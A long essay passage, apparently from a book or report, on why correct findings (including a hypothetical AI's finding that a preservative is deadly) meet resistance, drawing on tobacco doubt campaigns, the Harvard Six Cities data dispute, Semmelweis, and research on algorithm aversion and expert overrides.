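Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort by an interested party to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. The tobacco companies left unusually clear evidence of it, because lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Less than a year later, Reynolds and other companies claimed in a statement published in hundreds of newspapers that there was no proof smoking caused the disease. A 1969 memo from another company, Brown & Williamson, used the phrase "Doubt is our product" to describe the strategy.

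George Thurston, an air pollution scientist, recounts a later case in *Mandating the Release of Health Research Data* (1998). Paul Fischer of the Medical College of Georgia had found that 51 percent of the young children he tested connected the cartoon character Joe Camel with cigarettes. Reynolds, which used the character in its advertising, subpoenaed his data and reportedly asked for the children's names and telephone numbers. The college handed over his documents, consultants to the industry attacked the research, and Fischer resigned. A study that Reynolds funded found nearly the same recognition rate, 52 percent.

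Internal memoranda made public in January 1998 showed that Reynolds had discussed marketing to adolescents as young as 14, a practice it had repeatedly denied. Thurston infers that some people in the company must have known that Fischer's research had merit. The memoranda do show that the company's public position differed from its private one, but because they are about teenagers, they do not prove that anyone there knew Fischer's figure for small children was right.

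A company can manufacture doubt about a scientific finding without paying anyone to lie. It can look for scientists who already doubt the finding, fund their research and advertise the results. The scientists are sincere, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the company is sincere unless they see its internal documents, and most companies never have to publish theirs.

Research on medicines suggests how much a sponsor's money affects published results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined comparisons of drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 27 percent more often and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. If 60 of 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would.

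The reviewers did not find that the sponsored studies were conducted worse by the usual standards, and the studies were somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A company can get favourable results from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. It may also simply fund trials of drugs that already look promising. The review could not separate these explanations, and it did not cover food additives. It gives readers good reason to discount a sponsored study somewhat, but not to ignore it.

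### What a year of delay is worth

Suppose the preservative earns its maker 200 million dollars a year, and the company can spend 10 million on studies, expert witnesses and advertisements that dispute the AI's conclusion. If the campaign raises the chance of one more year on the market by 5 percentage points, the company breaks even, because the expected gain is 5 percent of 200 million dollars, or 10 million. If it raises the chance by more than that, the company can expect a profit.

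The company only needs the regulator to decide that the preservative requires another year of study, and doesn't have to convince anyone that it is safe. At 3,000 deaths a year, a campaign that just breaks even financially leads to 150 deaths on average.

This calculation leaves out the lawsuits that might follow. Suppose each further year of sales will eventually cost the company 300 million dollars in damages if the AI is right. A company that thinks the AI has a 2 percent chance of being right expects to pay 6 million, so the year is worth 194 million and the campaign must add just over 5 points to pay for itself. A company that puts the chance at 50 percent expects to pay 150 million, so the year is worth only 50 million and the campaign must add 20 points.

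So a company that sincerely believes its product is safe can have more reason to fight than one that suspects the truth, because it doesn't expect to lose lawsuits. But for a harm like this one, even a company that suspects the truth may not expect to lose. Heart disease has many causes, and hardly any widow could prove that bread killed her husband. If neither company fears having to pay damages, both have the same financial reason to spend the 10 million.

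The people who would benefit from a ban have far more at stake in total, but each of them has very little. If 300 million people eat the bread, 3,000 deaths a year means a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for each person. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars. At 10 million dollars each, the deaths cost 30 billion dollars a year, which is 150 times the company's earnings from the preservative but only 100 dollars per eater.

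A consumer with 100 dollars at stake won't commission a toxicology study, because they would pay the full cost and share the benefit with 300 million others. Each consumer does better to wait for someone else to act. Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The people the preservative will kill have much more at stake, but they don't know who they are. A regulator may therefore receive forty detailed submissions explaining why the AI's analysis is unreliable and a handful defending it, an imbalance that reflects only who could afford to prepare a submission.

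Concentrated interests don't always win. Health charities, government scientists, trial lawyers and the firm with the rival preservative can all argue on behalf of the bread eaters, some of them for money. The company that built the AI also profits if people believe the AI. AI may also make arguments much cheaper to produce. If the maker could run the same campaign for 1 million dollars, it would recover its money by raising the chance of delay by only half a percentage point. Charities could write replies just as cheaply, but the regulator would have to read everything, and the extra reading time would help the side that wants delay.

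### The Harvard Six Cities study

A long dispute over air pollution involved most of these elements, as well as objections that deserved an answer. In the mid-1970s, researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health began following 8,111 adults in six American cities. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993) compared the cities' death rates after 14 to 16 years, controlling for individual risk factors such as smoking. The death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 26 percent higher than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. Death rates were higher in cities with more fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel.

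The study had clear weaknesses, since it compared only six cities and did not show how the particles made people ill. But a much larger study in 1995, of 552,138 adults recruited by the American Cancer Society, found a 17 percent difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both, among many other studies, when it proposed the first national limits on fine particles.

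According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012), a history of the dispute from the researchers' side, the EPA estimated that the limits would prevent 15,000 premature deaths a year at a cost of $6 to $8 billion. Industry spokesmen put the cost in the hundreds of billions.

The request for the data began in May 1994, when two scientists wrote to the head of the EPA asking that at least two groups analyse the same key data to see whether they reached similar conclusions. One was George Wolff of General Motors, who then chaired the EPA's clean air advisory committee. The other was Roger McClellan, a former chair of the committee, who ran a toxicology institute that chemical and oil companies supported. They did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and their reasoning was sound, because the analyses were complicated and small differences in how a researcher handles smoking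 or weather can change the answer. Thurston, who recounts this history and also testified to Congress in 1997, notes that both men later spoke against the proposed limits.

By 1997 the request had become a campaign. An alliance of more than 500 companies, associations and interest groups asked the EPA to publish the data and keep its existing standards until other investigators had assessed the data. Mobil bought newspaper advertisements complaining that the data had never been made public. Harvard School of Public Health's history describes Douglas Dockery, who led the study, arriving at Congress to find people in white lab coats holding signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" The industry-backed group Citizens for a Sound Economy was paying them.

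American law gave companies a further reason to attack the science. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set its national standards on health grounds, without weighing the cost. A manufacturer who accepted that fine particles kill people, but thought the remedy far too expensive, could not win on that argument but could win by persuading the agency that the deaths had not been shown. John Graham, a Harvard professor who studied risk, objected to this rule because he thought officials would consider costs anyway and should do so in public.

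### Why Harvard refused

The researchers had promised never to release participants' personal information. Removing names would not have kept that promise, because someone could identify participants by matching the health records to public death records. Dockery's colleagues also worried that people would stop volunteering for such studies.

They also had a less high-minded reason. James Ware, one of the investigators and then the school's acting dean, later recalled expecting "endless aggravation" from a hostile group searching the data for something to attack. Critics could fairly say that any scientist would want to avoid this, including one whose work is wrong.

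The fear had some basis. Herbert Needleman, who had found that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, had to open his records to witnesses for the lead industry in a lawsuit. Thurston recounts that they wrote a long critique, which a law firm sent to the National Institutes of Health. A scientific misconduct investigation followed and cleared Needleman, who complained that such cases can keep a researcher from doing almost any other work.

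In January 1997 the EPA said it was confident in the Harvard study but asked the researchers to make their data available to interested parties. The researchers proposed that an independent body examine the data in confidence, and chose the Health Effects Institute, a Massachusetts research organisation that gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines. The EPA issued the limits that year without waiting for the result. If its estimate of 15,000 deaths a year was right, a three-year wait could have led to about 45,000 deaths, assuming that delaying the limits would have delayed the reductions in pollution by the same amount of time.

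In July 1997 Representative Robert Aderholt proposed a general rule requiring researchers with government grants to publish their raw data within ninety days of first reporting a result. His proposal lost 34 to 19. Senator Richard Shelby then added a single sentence to a 4,000-page spending bill for 1999. That sentence, known as the Shelby Amendment, lets people request data from federally funded research under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government records.

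### What the reanalysis found

The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which audited a sample of the original records and then repeated the calculations. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000) reported a few errors in coding and in the inclusion of participants, none of which materially changed the results. The team calculated an excess death rate of 28 percent in the most polluted of the six cities, compared with 26 percent originally, and 18 percent for the American Cancer Society study, compared with 17 percent originally.

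The team then tested whether the link between fine particles and deaths would disappear under different analyses. Adding factors that the original analysis had left out, such as marital status, physical activity and lung function, barely changed the results. When the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant.

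With access to the data, the team also found that the estimated effect was larger among people who had not finished high school. In the larger study, neighbouring cities had similar pollution levels and death rates, and correcting for this reduced the estimated effect. Sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, had its own association with mortality, and including it in the analysis weakened the association with fine particles. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

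This last result gave some support to Philip Abelson, a former editor of *Science*, who had asked how the EPA could reduce the harm from particles if it did not know which of them, if any, caused it. The reanalysis confirmed that dirtier air went with more deaths, but it left more doubt about whether the EPA was regulating the right pollutant. The institute's reviewers also warned that no single study of this kind could establish cause and effect.

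### The case for open data

The reanalysis is a good argument for opening data to other researchers. The original team had not reported these complications, and nobody could have found them without the records. When a rule costs billions, affected companies can reasonably ask to know whether its scientific basis holds up, even if they hope it doesn't. The public had also paid for much of the research.

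Ware, who had refused to release the records, later said that the Shelby Amendment was right in principle, but Dockery called it "a direct assault" on university research. Graham welcomed the reanalysis but was still asking in 2012 for the data to be made public, pointing out that governments in China, Brazil and elsewhere had based very expensive decisions on them.

At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Public Access to Research Data Used in Rule Making*, William Kovacs of the US Chamber of Commerce conceded that the amendment might be too broad, but said that no disclosure at all was bad for democracy. He said industry had no interest in individuals' identities. Wendy Baldwin of the National Institutes of Health agreed that sharing data allows people with different outlooks and methods to test a conclusion. But she objected to using the Freedom of Information Act for this,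 because researchers who share data in the usual way can set conditions, such as a ban on contacting participants, and the Act allows none.

David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, pointed out that the amendment applies only to federally funded research. A company can demand a university's data on its product while keeping its own studies confidential. If the principle is openness, it is hard to see why privately funded research should be exempt.

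A person can support open data and still think regulators should use a study whose data must stay private. Confidentiality makes errors harder to find, which is a reason to trust a study somewhat less, but it is not evidence that the study is wrong. The industry alliance asked the EPA to keep the old limits until others had assessed the data. It treated the lack of access as a reason not to act, and each year of delay was worth a great deal to its members.

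### From subpoena to "gold standard science"

The reanalysis did not end the dispute. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012), a longer follow-up of the same people, lists technical criticisms that people were still raising. For example, the statistician Suresh Moolgavkar had argued that the standard models might not control properly for other risk factors, and that there were few observations at pollution levels as low as current standards. Researchers can test these specific objections, and more years of data help with some of them.

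In August 2013 the science committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the data from the EPA. The Harvard Crimson reported that this was the committee's first subpoena in 21 years and passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans in favour. The committee promised to keep the records private, which met part of the confidentiality objection. Dockery and his co-author Arden Pope still refused to release them, and Pope pointed to two decades of studies with similar results. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist at Harvard, predicted that more scientific information would not change anyone's mind.

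In 2017, Francesca Dominici and colleagues published a study that did not depend on the confidential records. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how they used records that other researchers can also obtain, from Medicare, the national health insurance programme for older Americans. They found that fine particles raised death rates even at concentrations below the legal limit. People who objected only to the secrecy of the Six Cities data now had a similar result from much more accessible data.

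Opponents of the pollution limits had their own reanalysis. Enstrom (2018) told the EPA that he had re-examined part of the American Cancer Society data and found no robust relationship between fine particles and total mortality. Pope, Krewski and others had already published a reply disputing his methods. Access to the data let both sides argue in detail, but readers who could not judge the statistics still had to decide whom to trust.

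In April 2018 the EPA, under a new administrator, Scott Pruitt, proposed to stop relying on studies whose underlying data were not public. Supporters called such studies "secret science," and critics used the phrase as a name for the rule. Goldstein (2018), *Why the EPA's 'secret science' proposal alarms public health experts*, said the rule would exclude the Six Cities study. Bernard Goldstein, who had run the agency's research under President Reagan, noted that if Pruitt had been concerned about whether the findings were correct, he could have paid for new research or asked the National Academies to review the old.

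The final version, published on 6 January 2021, was milder. According to Williams's *EPA Finalizes Much-Criticized "Transparency" Rule*, the agency had to give preference to studies with available data when estimating how harm rises with exposure. Andrew Wheeler, by then the administrator, told The Washington Times (2021) that people who said the rule would weaken the agency's science had not read it. After the president changed two weeks after publication, the agency asked a federal court in Montana to strike the rule down, according to its *Implementation of Vacatur*. No one opposed the request, and the court granted it on 1 February. The court never had to decide whether preferring open data was good policy.

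In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* made data access part of federal policy again. It directs agencies to publish the data behind influential scientific information as far as practicable, with exceptions for sensitive personal and confidential business information. The order does not forbid agencies to use studies with private data, but it directs them to consider the transparency of the data when they decide how much weight a study deserves. An official could use that provision to make a modest adjustment or to disregard a study altogether.

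The EPA has so far reported nothing like the 2021 rule. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (January 2026) commits the agency to publishing data when feasible and mentions a secure system for giving access to some private data. A second 2026 report with the same title lists eleven further actions, from renewing advisory committees to reducing animal testing, and none of them bars studies that rely on confidential records. One is a proposal to use the executive order's approach to weighing evidence when evaluating chemicals already on the market.

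Critics are more worried about how officials will use their discretion. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that the order puts political appointees in charge of enforcement. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression of Science* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) argues that agencies have already cited the standard to justify removing scientific information from public view, even though the policy calls for openness.

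The argument over fine particles has moved towards costs. In January 2026, Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the agency would stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. The agency had also asked a federal appeals court to cancel a stricter particle standard from 2024, but the court unanimously refused on 26 June, according to Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot pollution*. Lawrence (2026), in *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*, reported that the ruling also went against states and industry groups, and that litigation over how to implement the standard continues. The EPA had argued that its previous leaders exceeded their legal authority and failed to consider the cost to businesses (Daly, 2026),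 and the medical records of 8,111 people have no bearing on either argument.

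## Experts whose skills and standing are at stake

A university toxicologist who has never taken money from the bread company still has a lot to lose if the AI is right about the preservative. Suppose she has spent fifteen years learning to run and interpret animal studies, sits on the committee that decides what counts as adequate evidence of safety, and signed the report that cleared this additive. If an AI can identify a deadly preservative from sales records and hospital data, some of her training is worth less, her committee's standards look too weak, and her best-known judgement was wrong. She is also one of the few people who could find a mistake in the AI's analysis, because the work that gave her a stake in the answer also taught her the subject. A regulator who ignored every expert with something to lose would therefore have hardly anyone left who could check the AI's conclusion.

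In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber complained in the journal *Science* that scholars had paid much more attention to religious and ideological resistance to discoveries than to resistance by scientists themselves. He discussed both scientists' attachment to existing theories and methods and the effect of professional standing. In one of his examples, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh because his name was missing from it and the committee took the author for a crank. The committee found merit in the paper once it learned who had written it. Judging a paper by its author's name can be reasonable when most papers by unknown authors are bad, but at least one of the committee's two verdicts can't have been based on what the paper said.

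Martin (1978), in *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*, argued that sociologists should pay more attention to scientists' vested interests in their own expertise. He was writing about how scientists respond to unorthodox ideas. Anyone whose theory is rejected by specialists can use his explanation, even if the theory is wrong.

### Handwashing in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis is the most famous victim of expert resistance, but historians have found problems with most of the popular version of his story. In that version, he discovered that handwashing saved women in childbirth, but his colleagues could not bear the thought that their own hands were killing patients, so they drove him out and stopped washing, and the women began dying again.

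Vienna's main hospital had two maternity divisions. Medical students, who often came straight from dissecting corpses, worked in the First Division, while student midwives, who did no dissections, worked in the Second. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed far more women in the First. In May 1847 Semmelweis, then an assistant to the professor, began making everyone in the First Division wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The fever killed 45 women there in 1848, down from between 238 and 521 in each of the preceding years. The death rate in 1848 was 1.27 percent, compared with more than 7 percent in 1840–1846.

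These figures come from *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020), which also translates an 1850 French medical editorial about them. The editors accepted that deaths had fallen but not that handwashing was the reason, because epidemics of childbed fever were known to come and go unpredictably. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, made the same objection.

The objection was sensible, because the monthly death rate had ranged from under 1 percent to over 22 percent in 1841, and had been below 4 percent in each of the first three months of 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine. Semmelweis's supporters did not help his case when they first announced his results, because they compared the months after washing began with April and May 1847, two unusually bad months in which about 17 percent of the women died.

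The Second Division provided a good answer to the objection, though. It served as a comparison group, because women went to one division or the other depending mainly on the day they arrived. In 1848 the two divisions had almost the same death rate, 1.27 and 1.33 percent. Chance was an unlikely explanation, since the epidemic would have had to fade in the First Division alone, just as the washing began. In *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) call the arrangement almost a randomised trial. They think the main resistance was "eminence-based", meaning that it depended on the standing of senior doctors. For example, when a colleague proposed a commission to examine the results, Klein protested, possibly because he was not to be a member, and the ministry stopped the commission.

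Semmelweis lost his post in March 1849, and his successor, Carl Braun, opposed his theory for years. If doctors had stopped washing because they disbelieved Semmelweis, deaths should have risen under Braun. Jadraque and Carter (2017) counted the deaths in *What happened at Vienna’s Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis’s contract ... was terminated?* About 2.2 percent of the women had died during the 22 months of washing under Semmelweis. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, Braun's division had 66 more deaths than it would have had at that rate. If the death rate had returned to its 1846 level, there would have been about 2,200 more. Jadraque and Carter conclude that Braun probably kept the chlorine washing, as he said he had.

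Lynøe and colleagues say the division continued the washing only half-heartedly, and point out that the death rate reached 9.1 percent in 1854. Jadraque and Carter's count ends in 1853, so both accounts could be right about the years they cover.

Braun rejected the claim that childbed fever had only one cause. Semmelweis came to define the disease as the result of absorbing decaying animal matter, at a time when doctors thought most diseases had many causes. Braun listed thirty causes of childbed fever. Infection from corpses was number 28, but he gave it nearly a third of his discussion and said that students who had touched a corpse should not examine women that day. He therefore acted on a good deal of the theory despite disbelieving much of it. According to Lynøe and colleagues, many other European doctors also rejected the theory but still adopted handwashing.

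*Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* rejects some writers' claim that Semmelweis's difficult personality was to blame for the resistance to his theory, calling it another myth. The best-documented objection was about cause and effect, and a doctor could have raised it without any wounded pride. Pride may well have affected how his colleagues read the figures, though, and accepting his theory meant accepting that they had carried the disease to their own patients.

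### Waiting for the opponents to die

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth doesn't win by convincing its opponents, but because they eventually die and a generation grows up that is used to the idea. If this were generally true, many people could die before toxicologists accepted that a bread preservative was dangerous. A toxicologist who is 45 today might stay influential for another 25 years, during which a preservative that kills 3,000 people a year would kill 75,000.

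Tests have given Planck's principle little support. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond looked at when 67 British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Younger scientists tended to accept it sooner, but age explained less than 10 percent of the variation. Diamond later found that age was also a weak factor in whether economic historians took up statistical methods. Peter Messeri found that older geologists were quicker than younger ones to accept the theory that the continents move.

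In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a different version of the idea. They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them by the age of 61. They then compared 3,076 narrow research areas in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar areas whose leading scientists had lived.

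After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent compared with the other areas, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The co-authors had been writing only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose slightly, although that increase could have been due to chance. Among papers by people who had never worked with the star, the number in the most cited 1 percent in the life sciences rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

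This is weaker evidence for Planck than it seems, because few of the stars had been in a position to keep these people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. The newcomers were mostly scientists from other fields who had published little or nothing in the area before. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist had put them off, since the increase was concentrated in areas that had lost an especially eminent one. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter when the star's close collaborators controlled funding or journals.

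The newcomers' papers did not generally overturn the star's work, and outsiders had apparently offered few conclusions to reject while the star was alive, so this isn't a case of experts rejecting true conclusions until they died. A famous toxicologist's reputation might discourage a young scientist from putting their name to an AI's result about the preservative, even though it will not discourage the AI from doing the analysis.

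### Clinicians and formulas

Experts were refusing to defer to machines long before language models existed. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who also practised as a psychotherapist, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would commit another crime. A clinician could study the case and form a judgement, or a clerk could put a few facts into a formula with fixed weights. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

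By 2000 William Grove and colleagues had compared formulas with clinicians across 136 studies from medicine and psychology, and the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and eight favoured the clinician. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar advantage, about 13 percent, in a 2006 review of predictions by mental health professionals. So a clinician who refused to use a formula often did about as well as the formula, but rarely better.

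Grove and Meehl also collected the reasons clinicians gave for refusing. Some said that statistics describe groups and are no use for judging an individual patient. But someone allowed only one draw from either of two bags will still choose the bag with the higher share of winning tickets. Others said it was dehumanising to treat a patient as a number. That is a complaint about how patients should be treated, and a clinician could make it while accepting that the formula was more accurate.

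A better argument was that a formula misses what a skilled interviewer notices. But in Grove's review, clinicians did even worse relative to the formula when they had interviewed the person. Perhaps a vivid impression from the interview distracted them from duller facts that were better predictors.

Grove and Meehl suspected that fear of unemployment and damage to clinicians' self-image motivated some of these arguments. They may have been right, but they championed the formulas and had their own reputations to protect. The accuracy comparisons are much stronger evidence against the clinicians than guesses about their motives.

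### After the machine makes a mistake

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for human judgement over a machine's, even when they know the machine is more accurate. In one of their experiments, participants and a statistical model each used information from students' applications to predict how well the students would do in business school. Beforehand, only some participants saw predictions from the model and how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a human's.

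People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. When the model made mistakes, participants lost confidence in it more quickly than in a human who made similar ones.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise it. They revised their estimates more when told the advice came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from other people. These participants had not seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference between the two sets of experiments. Their preference for the algorithm was also weaker when the alternative was their own judgement rather than someone else's.

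Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. These professionals relied on the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. They may simply have been confident in themselves, since they seemed to discount advice from people as well.

Some mistakes damage trust much more than others. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people judge an AI as they would judge a person. Someone who can't do an easy sum probably can't do a hard one either, so people take failure at an easy task as a very bad sign, even though an AI that fails at an easy task may still be able to do a hard one.

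One study tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, on 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. It solved 82 percent, while the average person solved 67 percent. The model was about as likely to fail a problem that people found easy as one they found hard, but participants expected it to do better on the easy ones. They also lowered their opinion of it more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and raised it more when it solved a hard problem. Current models are far better at mathematics, but they can still fail where a competent person would not.

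A second experiment used a chatbot that gives mostly very useful answers to parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. Half saw useless answers that resembled a sensible reply, and the rest saw equally useless answers that were stranger. Suppose a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on whether to put it in the front or the back would be useless, but advice on the best brand of baby food would be both useless and strange. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and some articles, 49 percent of those who saw the more sensible mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger ones.

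If a human colleague's report called rye a kind of wheat, a toxicologist might reasonably stop reading. An AI could make the same mistake in its report on the preservative and still be right about the deaths. She would do better to check how often the AI had been right about similar questions, including in reports that contained silly mistakes. Judging an AI as if it were human can also make people trust it too much. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people who had seen an AI do well on hard problems often gave it the easy ones too, although humans were better at those.

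### Radiologists and judges

In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues studied about 180 professional radiologists, whose job takes a decade to learn, as they read chest X-rays. For each case, the researchers varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

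The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own when both came from the same image. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50 percent before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the chance to 60 percent, while the AI estimates 80 percent. If the two estimates were based on separate evidence, combining them would give about 86 percent. But if the AI has already taken the same shadow into account, a radiologist who answers 86 percent has counted it twice, and the right answer is closer to 80.

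Someone who trusts their own judgment a little too much and has never learned how to combine overlapping opinions would make both mistakes, even without wounded pride. Radiologists might also give the AI too little weight to defend their profession, and this experiment could not separate the two explanations.

In some American courts, an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain a defendant before trial, based on the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Judges can override it, but their overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this problem by comparing judges whose cases were assigned more or less at random. Almog (2025) recounts in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* that 90 percent of the judges did worse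 than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most of those judges, the overrides were no better than random choices.

This means that almost all the judges would have predicted misconduct better by always following the algorithm. But the algorithm's score measures only risk, so an override wasn't necessarily a mistake, or even a sign that the judge disbelieved the algorithm. A judge might accept that a defendant is a fairly high risk and release her anyway because her children would otherwise go into care.

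### Being seen to follow the machine

A professional may also believe an AI is right and still override it because of how following it would look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this with 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork, who sorted images into categories. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. A human resources specialist would review the results, and the best workers could come back for double the pay.

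Workers who knew that a specialist would see only how many answers they got right switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases. The rate was 26.2 percent among workers who knew the specialist would also see how often they switched. This second group got fewer answers right, 76.4 percent against 79.1. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no better, and they did not get better at telling when to follow the AI.

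All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI, so following good advice should have counted in their favour. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their excellent records made no difference. When Almog let workers choose a quality to highlight in public feedback about them, those whose feedback would also reveal their use of AI were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence in their own judgement.

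The workers were right to fear that taking the AI's advice would count against them. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, and the raters' pay depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were matched with. The raters marked a worker down slightly more for taking the AI's advice three extra times than for giving one wrong answer.

The effect doesn't depend on money. In an earlier experiment with 220 people, everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the caller, whom they had never met, would also tell them how their use of the AI compared with other people's. This reduced their use of it by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7, according to Almog.

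Professionals might have more to fear than people sorting blurred pictures of bears and bicycles, because their careers depend on their skills. Almog cites a study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which doctors thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. But Almog also discusses research by Alex Albright, who suggests that an algorithm's recommendation may help protect judges' reputations by giving them cover when a decision turns out badly.

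Disputing the AI would show that a toxicologist thinks for herself. If she agreed with it, people might wonder why they needed her. She could recommend further study even if she privately thought the AI was probably right.

### When the expert knows something more

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor is very likely to go to the cinema on a Friday night. If you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula, because it doesn't take injuries into account. You don't need a study to see that its prediction no longer applies.

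Experts are therefore justified in overriding a machine when they have relevant information that it lacks. In the X-ray experiment, for example, the patient's clinical history made radiologists more accurate. The 10 percent of judges who beat the bail algorithm when they overrode it seemed to make better use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked, and to be less swayed by dramatic recent events. Clinicians beat the formula in eight studies, 6 percent of the total, and Grove and Meehl thought this was probably due to a mixture of luck and the extra information that clinicians had in most of those studies.

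One of these percentages counts studies and the other counts judges. Even a judge who does badly overall is sometimes right, so neither percentage estimates how often an override is right. But they do suggest that experts think they have a good reason to override much more often than they do. In hiring, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled a test's recommendations often seemed to be following personal biases rather than useful private information.

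People can learn which things they judge better than an algorithm does. Almog describes a study by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills of child protection workers who decided whether to investigate reported families. The workers knew that the algorithm had learned only from records of families' backgrounds, and that they alone had the details of the call. Their managers encouraged them to consult the algorithm, and they were trained in what they could judge better than it could. Combining human and algorithm brought an improvement in this case.

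The toxicologist can apply the same test to her own doubts. She might know that one of the nine countries changed how its doctors record heart disease the year the preservative came on the market. That could create a false link between the preservative and heart disease, and anyone can check whether the AI allowed for it. If she can say only that the result feels wrong after thirty years in the field, she may still be right, but she is in much the same position as the clinicians who trusted their interviews. A superhuman AI that has read every published paper will also leave her fewer broken legs to find than a formula with five inputs did. Those that remain are likely to be facts nobody wrote down, such as which laboratory handled its rats carelessly.

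## When distrusting a correct AI is reasonable

Even people with no money, reputation or cherished belief at stake can have good reason not to believe a very accurate AI's true conclusion. It is enough that they find the conclusion unlikely and are not quite sure the AI is reliable. A surprising claim is evidence about its source as well as its subject, so a sensible listener revises their beliefs about both.

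*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a woman, Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that vaccination causes autism. Anna believes it doesn't, so she should trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, she should also consider the claim more likely than before.

### Two readers of the same warning

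Suppose the AI tells two readers that the preservative is harmful. Neither reader wants a particular answer. Before hearing this, both thought there was a 70 percent chance that the AI was reliable, meaning that it correctly classifies 99 percent of harmful additives and 99 percent of harmless ones. They gave a 30 percent chance that it was slanted, meaning that it calls additives harmful 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are. Reader A had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the preservative was harmful, perhaps because most approved additives are safe. Reader B had thought the chance was 50 percent.

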